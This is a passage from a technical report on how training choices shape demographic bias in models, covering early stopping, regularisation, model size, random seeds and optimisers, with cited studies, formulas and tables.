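This gap is permanent, unlike the one in the worked example. The two groups follow slightly different rules and have different variances, and no single set of linear weights can be best for both.

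The case closest to a stereotype is the one where the groups have different centres. Group membership is then easy to read off the input, and if one group has more positive labels than the other, it also helps to predict the label. Jain and colleagues call this a spurious correlation. Write v for the squared distance of each centre from the midpoint between them, and η for twice the learning rate. When both groups have the same variance and the same rule, the classifier learns the group cue and the true rule over times of about

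τ(group cue) = 1 / [ η (v + Δ) ]  and  τ(true rule) = 1 / (ηΔ)

In the paper's example, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the classifier learns the cue about 160 times as fast. The cue alone classifies 90% of the examples correctly. The classifier first lines up almost perfectly with the cue, then slowly turns towards the true rule. Early in training, a hiring model of this kind would rate applicants by their group, and only later by their qualifications, so stopping early would leave the stereotype in place.

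When the groups differ in all these respects at once, training can have three phases, and the favoured group can change twice. The cue has its effect first, helping the group whose labels are more uniform. Variance then determines which group is ahead, and finally the groups' shares of the data begin to have an effect.

Jain and colleagues then looked for these changes in small nonlinear networks trained on real images. With MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network had to detect whether a digit was rotated. The digits 0 to 4 formed one group and 5 to 9 the other, and image brightness took the place of variance. When the brighter group supplied a tenth of the examples, the network did better on it at first and on the darker majority later. When rotated digits were also more common in one group than in the other, the group on which the network did better changed twice. With CIFAR10,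 a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network did better first on a bright minority and then on the darker majority. Changing the groups' shares of the data made almost no difference until late in training, as the theory predicts.

The team chose the brightness and the shares in these experiments to produce the effect, so the results show that it also occurs in nonlinear networks, but not how often it arises without such choices. A more natural test used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. A network predicted one labelled attribute, such as whether the person was young, while another, such as blond hair, defined the groups. The lead changed during training for some pairs of attributes, but not for several others. Jain and colleagues plotted three pairs in which it changed and gave no overall count. They also trained only one new layer on top of an existing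 network, which is close to the linear case they had solved.

Hooker's argument that early stopping harms some groups more than others therefore needs a qualification. Which group it harms can depend on the variances, the shares and the stopping time together, so the number of examples in each group is not enough to identify the harmed group.

### Simple patterns before complicated ones

Besides frequency and variance, the complexity of a rule affects when a network learns it. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) found that image classifiers begin with an essentially linear rule and add more complicated ones later. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which properties of the data a network uses at each stage.

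The first test case was a single artificial neuron that had to separate two classes of points. Its weights first pointed from the average of one class towards the average of the other. The weights then adjusted to the covariances, which describe how widely the points spread and how the coordinates vary together. They responded to finer details of the classes' shapes only after that.

No such calculation is available for deep networks, so Refinetti and colleagues trained them on imitations of CIFAR10. The crudest imitation kept only the averages and covariances of each class of real photographs, and its images were unrecognisable blurs. For about the first 50 steps, a standard image network trained on the blurs classified real photographs as accurately as one trained on the real ones, so the extra detail in real photographs had made no difference by then. With more realistic imitations from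 two image generators, the match lasted for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A network pretrained on another image collection learned in the same order.

The effect on a stereotype therefore depends on how the cue appears in the image. In Zhao and colleagues' cooking photographs, a kitchen could raise the score for "woman". If kitchens differ from other backgrounds in average colour, a network can use that difference almost immediately, but it needs finer detail to recognise the person. The model would then rely on the stereotype most at the start of training, and less once it could recognise the person. This is an inference, because Refinetti and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not bias. They also tested their idea only on CIFAR10 and suggested language as a subject for later work.

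Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a comparable order in language models. They examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, in three architectures. At each checkpoint, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to words in ordinary sentences with n-gram counts, which are counts of how often each sequence of n words appears in its training text. The model's probabilities first came to resemble the frequencies of single words. Their resemblance to the frequencies of two-word sequences peaked later, followed by three-word sequences, and so on up to five.

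The team also predicted the probability the models gave a word from the word's frequency, the frequency of the five-word sequence ending in it, and how similar its meaning was to that of the words before it. These three quantities explained 86 to 98% of the variance when single-word frequency had the most influence, and at least half at every point after the first steps of training. Late in training, the models, especially the smaller ones, still gave common words more probability than the five-word counts justified.

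A model that has learned only single-word frequencies will prefer "he" to "she" after "The nurse said that", and after the same phrase with any other occupation, because "he" is more common in English text. Two-word counts do not help, because the word before the pronoun is "that". Only a sequence of at least four words, "nurse said that she", connects the pronoun with the nurse. On this account, a general lean towards men should appear first and stereotypes about particular occupations later. Similarity of meaning could make the stereotypes appear sooner, since it influences the models early in training and "nurse" lies close to female words in embeddings. Michaelov and colleagues did not test pronouns or occupations.

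If a model learns a stereotype late in training, stopping early should reduce it. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) report one such case in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*. An earlier checkpoint of a language model scored 92.5% better on a measure of gender fairness and lost only 1.7% in accuracy on a word prediction test. In the hiring example, by contrast, the model learned the group cue first, so stopping early preserved the stereotype. The effect of stopping early depends on whether the model learns the stereotype before or after the information that would correct it.

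Michaelov and colleagues' results also give some support to the view that data determines bias. The order of learning was nearly the same for every random seed, and after the first 80 steps the probabilities from three architectures trained on the same text correlated at 0.93 or higher. The training process determines how much weight each count has at a given moment, but it does so in much the same way in every run. However, these correlations cover all kinds of words, so two models could assign similar probabilities to most of them and still differ on a particular stereotype.

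Simplicity may not be the real cause. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that networks may instead favour patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that in natural data these tend to be the simple ones. The two explanations predict different results for a cue that is simple but rare, such as an unusual word that almost always appears with one gender. A network that favours simplicity should learn the cue early, while one that favours frequency should learn it late.

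### When an early cue blocks later learning

A cue that a model learns early has a head start, and it can also prevent the model from learning other cues properly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

The order of learning matters because a model learns mainly from its mistakes. With the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, each example changes the weights of the features it contains by an amount proportional to 1 − p. In a choice between two classes, p starts at 0.5, so 1 − p is also 0.5. Suppose the model quickly learns one feature that raises p to 0.99. Then 1 − p falls to 0.01, and the example changes the weight of every feature it contains by a fiftieth of the original amount. This slows the learning of a second feature that the model has barely begun to learn, even if that feature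 is more reliable than the first. This could not happen in the two-weight example because no training example contained both features.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the fully trained model's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network, with two classes and two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength. It also describes a small network trained to separate two curved bands of points. When a narrow gap between the bands allowed a nearly straight boundary, the network used mostly the horizontal position of the points and neglected the vertical. Longer training, the Adam optimizer, and a different architecture did not change this.

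The same paper tested coloured digits. In the training images, colour agreed with the label 80 or 90% of the time, but in the test images it agreed only 10% of the time. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. The researchers then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the model from becoming too confident and so preserves the signal from other features. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, out of a best possible 75%. The new network had still learned the colour cue, and did just as badly when colour was the only information available. But its predictions were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour.

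An experiment on CelebA shows how this can affect people. Networks learned to tell blond hair from dark hair, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training pictures. An ordinary network had an average accuracy of 94.6%, but only 40.4% for blond men. Adding a penalty on the outputs lowered the average to 91.6% and raised accuracy for blond men to 83.2%. The photographs were the same in both cases, so this is direct evidence on question (b). The hair itself is probably a starved feature, because being a man predicts dark hair so well that the network learns too little about the hair. The size of the improvement also reflects the researchers' careful tuning of four penalty settings, two for each hair colour. For the coloured digits, they had used the test images to choose the settings.

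## How model size, regularisation and easy group cues set the final bias

In the two-weight example of the previous section, the gap between the common and the rare feature closed once training had gone on long enough. Most developers, however, also add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay or ridge regularisation, so that the model does not fit the accidents of its training examples too closely. With a penalty of strength λ, the loss becomes

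L = ½ [ 0.9 (1 − w₁)² + 0.1 (1 − w₂)² ] + ½ λ (w₁² + w₂²)

For a feature that appears in a share p of the examples, the data now raise the weight at speed p(1 − w) and the penalty lowers it at speed λw. The weight settles where the two speeds are equal:

w = p / (p + λ)

With λ = 0.1, the common feature's weight ends at 0.9 and the rare one's at 0.5. Longer training does not close this gap of 0.4. The penalty is equally strong for both weights, but the common feature has nine times as many examples to counteract it.

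| Penalty λ | Final w₁ (90% of examples) | Final w₂ (10% of examples) | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The gap is largest at a penalty of 0.3 and shrinks beyond that, because a very strong penalty prevents the model from learning either feature. Stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty. An unpenalised run stopped at time t ends up roughly where a full run with λ = 1/t would. At t = 10 the unpenalised example had a gap of 0.37, close to the 0.40 in the table for λ = 0.1.

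### How a penalty shifts weight to a group cue

A penalty can also make a model rely on information it does not need. Suppose a hiring model should score applicants by their qualifications, x. Its input also includes a group cue, y, which has a correlation of α with x but no bearing on the correct score. Both have a variance of 1. With plenty of data and no penalty, a linear model gives x a weight of 1 and y a weight of 0. With a penalty, the weight on the cue becomes

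αλ / [ (1 + λ)² − α² ]

For α = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the weight on the group cue y is 0.14, and the weight on the qualifications falls to 0.81. The penalty applies to squared weights, so two smaller weights incur a smaller penalty than a single large one. As a result, the model gives different scores to equally qualified applicants whose group cues differ. A cue with large values is penalised even less, because a small weight on it has a large effect on the score. If the values of y were three times as large, the cue's effect on the score would be 0.17, and if they were a third as large, it would be 0.06.

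Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, worked out the general case of many features and a limited number of noisy examples. They measured reliance on the cue by keeping each example's cue, replacing everything else with unrelated values, and checking whether the output still varied with the original label. With no penalty and enough examples to determine all the weights, the average reliance was zero. They also proved that the penalty with the lowest error on new data lies in a range where reliance is positive and increases with the penalty. In this setting, an engineer who tunes the penalty only for accuracy will build in some reliance on the group.

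### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested the role of easy cues in deep networks. They used datasets of small images, mainly Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). They randomly labelled half of the classes positive and half negative, and trained networks to tell the two apart. To create two groups, they inverted some of the images. Networks can detect inversion easily, and in a preliminary test one recognised inverted CIFAR-100 images 96% of the time. The team could then set the data bias exactly, for example by inverting 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones.

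They measured amplification with Wang and Russakovsky's group-to-task difference. There was none when inversion was unrelated to the label, since the data had no bias to amplify. When the two were partly correlated, the networks consistently exaggerated the link. This exaggeration generally grew as the data became more biased, until the correlation was nearly perfect.

Changing the network while keeping the data the same also changed the amplification, which bears directly on question (b). Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers from 8 to 110, the number of channels in the first layer from 4 to 64, and the weight decay over a thousandfold range. In each case, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity. They suggest that a small network relies on inversion because it cannot extract much else, while a very large one can recognise both the class and the group and uses the group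 to become more confident.

Accuracy kept rising with depth and width even where amplification was also rising, so it was a poor guide to amplification. Accuracy was highest with a weight decay of 0.00019, but amplification was lowest with a stronger one, 0.00052. This doesn't match the linear theory, in which a penalty somewhat stronger than the most accurate one increases reliance on the cue. The two studies measured different things, but their disagreement means that an engineer can't rely on the theory to decide whether to strengthen or weaken the penalty in a deep network.

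The amount of training data also affected amplification. The team trained networks on 10 to 100% of CIFAR-100, keeping the number of training steps constant. Once the training set passed a certain size, more data meant less amplification. Amplification was also lower with very little data, probably because the networks memorised individual images and never learned the general link with inversion.

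Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks did well on images whose group matched the usual label and badly on the rest. It faded as they slowly improved on the rest, but rose slightly whenever the learning rate dropped. To test whether the ease of the group cue was responsible, the researchers swapped the cue and the task, so that the network had to detect whether an image was inverted and the image's content defined the group. Early in training, the predictions were now less biased than the data, and this dampening had largely disappeared by the end.

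A last experiment varied the ease of the group cue continuously by blending two CIFAR-10 photographs into each image, one showing the class and the other the group. When the class photograph was much more visible, the networks reduced the bias. As the group photograph became more visible, amplification rose and eventually became positive. The correlation between group and class was the same throughout each series, so counting how often they occurred together could not have predicted whether the network would amplify or reduce the bias. However, all of these groups were artificial, and every task had only two classes.

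### Many weak clues that favour one class

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) showed that many weak cues can amplify bias even without an obvious one. The experiment used generated data split evenly between two classes. Each class had one reliable feature, and up to 1,000 unreliable features all pointed slightly towards class 1. The best possible classifier would predict the two classes equally often. But a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on limited data gave the unreliable features too much weight, and their errors added up. With 1,000 of them, the share of examples it assigned to class 1 was 24.1 percentage points above the true share. The excess shrank as the number of examples grew.

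The size of the bias also depended on the training algorithm and the number of examples. On data of this kind, gradient descent produced a bias consistently, while L-BFGS, a different optimiser for the same loss, produced a weaker one under fewer conditions. A linear support vector machine had little bias when the team trained it with a standard specialised solver, but as much as the other models when they used gradient descent. The unreliable features all pointed the same way, which fits the argument that a consistent bias must originate in the data.

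Leino and colleagues then trained a network to predict which CelebA faces were labelled "attractive", as 50.4% of them were. The share of faces that the network predicted to be attractive differed from this figure by 7.7 percentage points. Removing the weak features from its final layer reduced the difference to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%.

Some amplification is unavoidable if accuracy is the only aim. When the features provide little information about the class, the best guess is the more common class. If that class makes up 75% of the examples and the two classes are only half a standard deviation apart, the paper's formula implies that the most accurate classifier predicts it about 99% of the time.

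### When a large model memorises the exceptions

An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, so it can rely on a group cue and still make no training errors by memorising the examples where the cue is wrong. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this can make larger models worse for minorities. They trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare, and weighted the loss so that each combination of gender and hair colour counted equally. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. In networks wide enough to fit all the training images, the worst-group error rate exceeded 60%, even though average accuracy improved.

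Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. Imagine 1,000 training examples in which a group cue agrees with the label 900 times, while the relevant feature is noisy and gives the right answer only 800 times. A model that uses the cue has to memorise 100 exceptions, and one that uses the relevant feature has to memorise 200, so training favours the cue. If the cue agreed only 700 times, training would favour the relevant feature. In a linear version of the problem, they proved that memorising more examples requires larger weights. Other researchers had already shown that training with the usual classification loss tends towards the smallest weights that fit all the data. Weighting the loss does not change that end point, which explains why it failed to protect blond men in the wide networks.

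Simulations confirmed that the effect requires both a large majority and a cue that is less noisy than the relevant feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models did better on every group. The remedy was to cut the CelebA training set to 3.4% of its size, so that all four groups were equally large. A wide network trained on the remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

The finding depends on the weighted loss. With the ordinary loss, the worst group had high error rates at every model size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that across several image and language networks trained with the ordinary loss, larger models did not harm the worst group and sometimes helped it. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared training choices on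 seven image datasets and found that the optimiser, the learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights clearly affected error gaps between groups, while depth and weight decay mattered less.

### Unequal difficulty in balanced data

A model can be less accurate on one group than another even when the groups are the same size and group is not linked to label. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2022) tested groups that differed only in difficulty. In one task, the easy group required telling flowers from aquatic mammals, and the hard group required telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. The researchers trained a separate network on each group and measured the accuracy gap between the two. They then trained a single network on both groups and divided its accuracy gap by the gap between the separate networks.

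A ratio above 1 means that joint training widened the gap. The baseline here is a pair of separately trained models, whereas the rest of the report measures amplification against a skew counted in the data. Across 30 such tasks, the ratio was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a common image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a small and much older one. The simpler networks also had poor accuracy overall, so they may have narrowed the gap by doing badly on both groups. Widening ResNet-18 brought the ratio down almost to 1, stopping training early raised it, and weight decay had almost no effect.

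Bell and Sagun found the same thing with photographs of people. They trained ResNet-18 to estimate age from the FairFace collection of faces, after equalising the number of images and the age distribution across racial groups. The network did worst on faces that annotators had labelled as Black, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than separate training would have produced. For faces labelled as white, joint training narrowed the gaps. Adding Black faces, so that they outnumbered every other group by about 1.6 to 1, reduced the disadvantage.

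Such gaps are hard to predict from the data alone. In a preliminary experiment by Bell and Sagun, the distance between the average images of two classes explained about 6% of the variation in how accurately a network separated them. Other statistics might do better, but this obvious candidate clearly fails on question (a).

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, turned these observations into a theory that predicts the ratio exactly for simple models. The data contain two groups, each with its own spread of features, its own true rule and its own amount of noise in the labels. The model is ridge regression, the penalised linear model from the start of this section. Write R₁ and R₂ for the average squared errors on the two groups, f for the model trained on both, and f₁ and f₂ for the models trained on one group each. Then

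expected gap = | R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁) |

observed gap = | R₂(f) − R₁(f) |

amplification = observed gap / expected gap

To study model size, the theory includes a model in which a fixed random projection converts the input into m numbers and training adjusts only m weights. This behaves like a very simple neural network with m parameters. When the numbers of examples, features and parameters are all large, the error on each group is the sum of two terms. One comes from label noise, which in a joint model includes the noise of both groups. The other is systematic error, which grows with the penalty, the difference between the two groups' rules, and how much the projection leaves out.

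The formulas closely matched simulations and reproduced Bell and Sagun's main result that joint training can widen a gap in balanced data. Enlarging the model generally narrows the observed gap when there are more examples than features. When there are more features than examples, amplification peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and stays above 1 in larger models.

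The effect of the penalty also varies with model size. With a very strong penalty or very short training, the ratio is close to 1. As the penalty weakens or training continues, the ratio generally rises above 1 in models with more parameters than examples and falls below 1 in models with fewer. When the two numbers are close, the ratio first falls and then rises, so an intermediate penalty or stopping time gives the least amplification.

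Adding parameters does not always close the gap in error between groups. In one setting, the minority's data varied along extra features that were constant in the majority. For some ratios of features to examples, the minority's error levelled off above the majority's however large the model became. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that changing the data alone cannot remove the disparity if no model of the chosen type can represent one group's rule well.

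Subramonian and colleagues also trained deep networks on digits that they coloured red or green at random. They mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate network on each colour, the gap in error between the colours was large, but it was small when they trained one network on both, since the cleaner red examples also taught it to read green digits. Joint training can therefore help the disadvantaged group when both groups follow the same rule. The theory predicted this, although it describes linear models and may miss some of what happens in deep networks.

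### Depth in image generators

The models so far predict labels or numbers, whereas a diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Its network compresses the noisy image through a series of encoding blocks, then expands it. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models with two to six encoding blocks on handwritten sixes and nines, mixed in ratios from 60:40 to 90:10. Models with two blocks generated the digits in roughly their training proportions, while deeper models overproduced the more common digit.

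They repeated the test on CelebA, in which 58.32% of the faces are women's, and generated 10,000 faces.

| Encoding blocks | Women among generated faces |
|---|---|
| 2 | 59.67% |
| 2, enlarged | 59.15% |
| 3 | 60.82% |
| 4 | 62.78% |
| 5 | 69.64% |
| 6 | 71.15% |

The deepest model's bias exceeded the data's by nearly 13 points. In the digit experiments, the enlarged two-block model had almost as many parameters as the six-block one but behaved like the small two-block model. The extra bias therefore came from depth, not the number of parameters.

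Hakemi and colleagues think that deeper compression merges neighbouring training images, and that the majority within each merged cluster determines the output. This would amplify a skew in the training data. For example, if each generated face took the majority gender of three training faces picked at random, women would make up about 62% of the output, and larger clusters would raise the figure further. A 50:50 mixture would not change. This explanation fits the results for digits and faces, but it relies on an analogy with nearest-neighbour methods, and the researchers did not observe the merging directly.

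### Size in language models

In language models, whether bias grows or shrinks with model size can depend on the training text. Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, trained BERT in four sizes, from 11 to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, a broad web crawl, or both. They compared the probabilities of male and female pronouns in sentences about 28 occupations, after correcting for how likely each pronoun was when the occupation was hidden. As the models got larger, the gap between the pronouns grew slightly with Wikipedia, seemed to shrink with web text, and showed no consistent trend with the mixture.

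Other measures gave different results. When the models completed sentences about groups such as Muslims or elderly people, larger models used more negative words, whichever text they were trained on. But after further training to detect toxic comments, larger models wrongly flagged fewer harmless sentences that mentioned these groups, and these error rates varied less between groups.

The team compared the two corpora to explain the pronoun result and found that "professor" and "teacher" occurred with male pronouns significantly more often in Wikipedia. But "nurse" and "teacher" occurred with female pronouns more often in the web text, so the web text was not uniformly less stereotyped. The trends are also uncertain. Each combination of size and text had only one model, trained for just 8,000 steps, so some of the differences could be due to chance or to larger models being further from the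 end of their training.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of much more recent models, also found that the effect of size depends on the test. Larger language models showed more bias when asked to compare two groups directly. When the questions concerned one group at a time, bias was close to zero in most cases and size made hardly any difference. These models differ in their training data as well as in size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

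### One account for both directions

Loosening the constraints on a model can either increase or reduce its bias. The weight on a group cue is αλ / [(1 + λ)² − α²], where α is the correlation and λ is the strength of the penalty. For a correlation of 0.8, the weight is zero without a penalty, rises to a maximum of 0.25 at λ = 0.6, and falls towards zero again under stronger penalties. Weakening the penalty from 2 to 0.6 therefore increases the bias, but weakening it further to 0.1 reduces it. Under a very strong penalty the model learns almost nothing, and without a penalty it uses only the qualifications. The maximum lies at λ = √(1 − α²), so the penalty that produces the most bias depends on the data.

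If a larger model behaves like one with a weaker penalty, the same increase in size could raise the bias learned from one corpus and lower the bias learned from another. Bombari and Mondelli provide some theoretical support for treating size and penalty as interchangeable. They proved that a network with random features acts like a linear model whose penalty depends on the network's size. The same reasoning fits Hall and colleagues' small networks, which relied on the easy cue until they had the capacity to recognise the class.

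The formula doesn't fit every result. Amplification rose again in Hall and colleagues' largest networks. Sagawa and colleagues' wide networks failed on blond men because they could memorise exceptions, and the formula leaves out memorisation. In the diffusion models, depth made a difference but the number of parameters did not.

In the hiring example the cue has no bearing on the correct answer, but BERT is trained to predict the pronoun itself, so reproducing the association in the text lowers its loss. A larger model should therefore come closer to the level of bias in its corpus, which means bias should rise with size if smaller models understate it and fall if they overstate it. That would explain the opposite trends on Wikipedia and web text. Testing this would require measuring the pronoun gap for each occupation in each corpus on the same scale as in the models, but Ali and colleagues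 compared the corpora only with each other.

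## What changes when the data stay the same and the training run does not

We can test question (b) directly by training repeatedly on the same data, changing one thing about the training, and comparing the bias of the resulting models. The change can be as small as a new random seed. If two groups appear identically in the data, symmetry limits what any such change can do.

### Mirrored data and the average over seeds

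In the corpus described earlier, every sentence has a twin with the male and female words swapped. Let B be the probability that a trained model gives to "she" after "The nurse said that", minus the probability it gives to "he". Training starts from random weights, some of which belong to the word "he" and some to the word "she". Swapping these two sets of weights, and those of every other male and female pair, gives a mirror start. The program draws all the weights from the same distribution, so a start and its mirror are equally likely. Swapping each sentence with its twin also turns any order of the sentences into an equally likely mirror order.

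A run from the mirror start, with the sentences in mirror order, repeats every step of the original run with the genders exchanged. If the original run ends with a bias of B, the mirror run ends with −B. All possible runs pair off like this, and for each pair

average bias = ½ [ B + (−B) ] = 0

On mirrored data, the average bias over all seeds is therefore also zero. This holds for any learning rate, optimiser, number of layers or stopping point, provided that none of them treats male and female words differently. These choices can still affect the size of the bias in individual runs, but they cannot push it consistently in one direction. One set-up might produce biases of 0.01 and −0.01, and another 0.3 and −0.3.

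The conclusion is weaker for real data, where groups differ in several ways and those differences can bias a model in opposite directions. In Jain and colleagues' classifier, the favoured group depended on when training stopped. In Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' hate speech detectors, changing the embedding algorithm reversed an error gap. All the asymmetries in these cases came from the data, but training determined which of them prevailed and therefore the direction of the bias.

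Having equal numbers of examples does not make two groups interchangeable. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common first name is often a single token, while a rarer one may be split into several, so swapping the names changes the length of the input and which weights process it. Photographs can show darker faces with less contrast, depending on the camera and lighting. Bell and Sagun's network did worst on faces labelled as Black even with balanced data.

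### A lean before training begins

A bias that averages to zero over many seeds can still be large in the one model that someone uses. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) showed that a single network can lean heavily towards one answer before any training.

A network that sorts images into dogs and cats computes a score for each class and picks the higher one. Before training, when its weights are random, it may call about half of the images dogs or put almost all of them in one class, depending on its design. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so its outputs average above zero. The random weights of the last layer turn this positive average into a fixed offset for each class's score. If the two offsets differ by much more than the scores vary from image to image, the network picks the same class almost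 every time.

The strength of the effect depends on the ratio

γ = variance of the offset across random starts / variance of the score across images

For a very wide network, the paper's formulas imply that the share of images assigned to "dog" is

G = Φ( √γ × Z )

Here Z is a random number from a standard bell curve, fixed by the starting weights, and Φ(x) is the probability that another such number falls below x. If γ is 0, every network assigns half of the images to each class. If γ is 1, all shares from 0 to 100% are equally likely, so one network in five assigns at least 90% of the images to a single class. If γ is 10, more than two thirds of networks do. For every γ, the average of G over all starting weights is one half, which follows from the symmetry argument.

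Francazi and colleagues' experiments with images of dogs and cats matched this. A small network without ReLU usually split the images about evenly. One with ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, usually put nearly all of them in one class. Adding layers only strengthened an existing lean toward one class, while shifting the average input value away from zero could also create one.

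Training on balanced data removes the lean because the lean limits accuracy. With two equally common classes, a network that puts 90% of images in one class can be at most 60% accurate. The larger γ was, the longer Francazi and colleagues had to train before the lean disappeared, so it should matter most when training is short. The lean also appeared when they put new, untrained final layers on a pretrained network, which is how many developers adapt a model. The paper is about classes of images, not groups of people, and does not show that any demographic bias survives to the end of training.

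### Stereotypes across random seeds

Pretraining a language model is expensive, so researchers often measure the bias of one published copy and attribute the result to the architecture or the data. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) examined the risk of doing this. They cite D'Amour and colleagues (2020), who found that several copies of the same architecture differed substantially on "stress tests", which probe a model with unusually demanding examples.

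Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, changing only the starting weights and the order of the text. On top of each copy they trained five coreference systems, which match pronouns to people, and tested them on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between how strongly a system tied each occupation to one gender's pronouns and that occupation's gender balance in United States labour statistics. A correlation of 1 would mean that the system's treatment of pronouns follows the labour statistics exactly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two are unrelated.

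The correlation averaged 0.42 but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the pretraining seed. Accuracy did not reveal these differences, because it stayed near 62.6%, with a spread of 1.2 points. Some of the range came from training the coreference systems, but the team attributes a large part to the pretraining. All the correlations were positive, so the seed changed the strength of the stereotype but not its direction, as one would expect if the direction comes from the text.

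The same paper also measured the effect of changing the data, by pretraining each copy for another 50,000 steps on text in which a program had randomly swapped "he" and "she" and similar pronouns. The average correlation fell by 0.16, from 0.42 to 0.26, and most individual copies improved too. This drop is much smaller than the difference of 0.6 between the most and least biased of the original copies. The comparison exaggerates the importance of the seed, since the gap between two extreme runs will usually exceed a difference between two averages. But the ranges before and after the change overlapped (0.1 to 0.7 and 0.0 to 0.4), so a researcher who trained one model on each text could easily have concluded that swapping pronouns made the bias worse.

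The small number of occupations adds further uncertainty. Sellam and colleagues also pretrained 25 copies from scratch on the swapped text, which lowered the average correlation to 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the shorter treatment. This difference looked significant when they allowed only for the choice of seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also allowed for the choice of occupations (p = 0.13).

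A correlation of 0.19 after full pretraining on swapped text is compatible with the symmetry argument. Swapping pronouns leaves names and words such as "waitress" unchanged, so the swapped corpus is not a mirror image of the original. The coreference systems also learned from a separate dataset, which could have introduced its own stereotypes.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with models that predict the next word, as current language models do, instead of filling in missing words like BERT. The experiment used ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the Pile, a collection of English documents. Each seed set both the starting weights and how the program shuffled the documents and joined them into training sequences, so the experiment cannot separate these two influences.

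The timing of the bias was similar across runs. Between about steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, the models began to learn grammatical gender, such as which pronoun goes with which noun, and suddenly developed a strong preference for male words over female ones. Their score on the gender questions in CrowS-Pairs, which cover a wider range of stereotypes, rose less sharply around the same time. This broadly fits the order of learning that Michaelov and colleagues found.

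The bias scores varied considerably between seeds. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that this mostly reflects unreliable tests, with too few questions and some poorly written ones, rather than real differences in bias. The runs did answer the same questions differently, but those differences may not carry over to other questions. On a test of 300 sentence pairs, a stereotype score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of pairs alone, so a 3-point gap between two seeds could disappear with new pairs.

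Models of the same size trained with different seeds usually had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge. But the agreement between their answers and those of a reference run was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two models can therefore have the same overall score and still treat many cases differently.

### Optimisers and error gaps

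Unlike the seed, which is a matter of luck, engineers choose the optimiser deliberately. The evidence on its effects concerns differences in error rates between groups and related fairness measures, not stereotypes. There is a good theoretical reason to expect an effect, because plain gradient descent learns common features faster than rare ones, and methods like Adam narrow that gap. In experiments with photographs of faces and everyday scenes, Adam and RMSProp, another adaptive method, did better on fairness measures than plain gradient descent, at similar accuracy.

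The better optimiser can depend on the dataset. Tan and colleagues found that plain gradient descent was the better choice for recognising wavy hair in CelebA, whereas Adam was better for detecting malignant skin conditions in the Fitz17k dataset. One possible reason is that optimisers progress at different speeds, so a slow one may look unfair only because training stopped too early. Tan and colleagues conclude that using the same optimiser and learning rate for every method and dataset can produce misleading rankings of methods for reducing bias.

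Their benchmark also allows a rough comparison between changing the training and changing the data. Resampling changes how often the network sees different kinds of image, while GapReg leaves the images as they are and adds a penalty to the loss when the model treats groups differently. The table gives the performance gap between groups in percentage points, averaged over five runs, for the six datasets that show people. Performance means accuracy, except on the two medical datasets, HAM10000 and Fitz17k, where it means AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks malignant cases above benign ones.

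| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | Resampled data | Penalty in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 6.76 | 6.98 | 5.90 |
| UTKFace, race | 2.26 | 2.56 | 1.91 |
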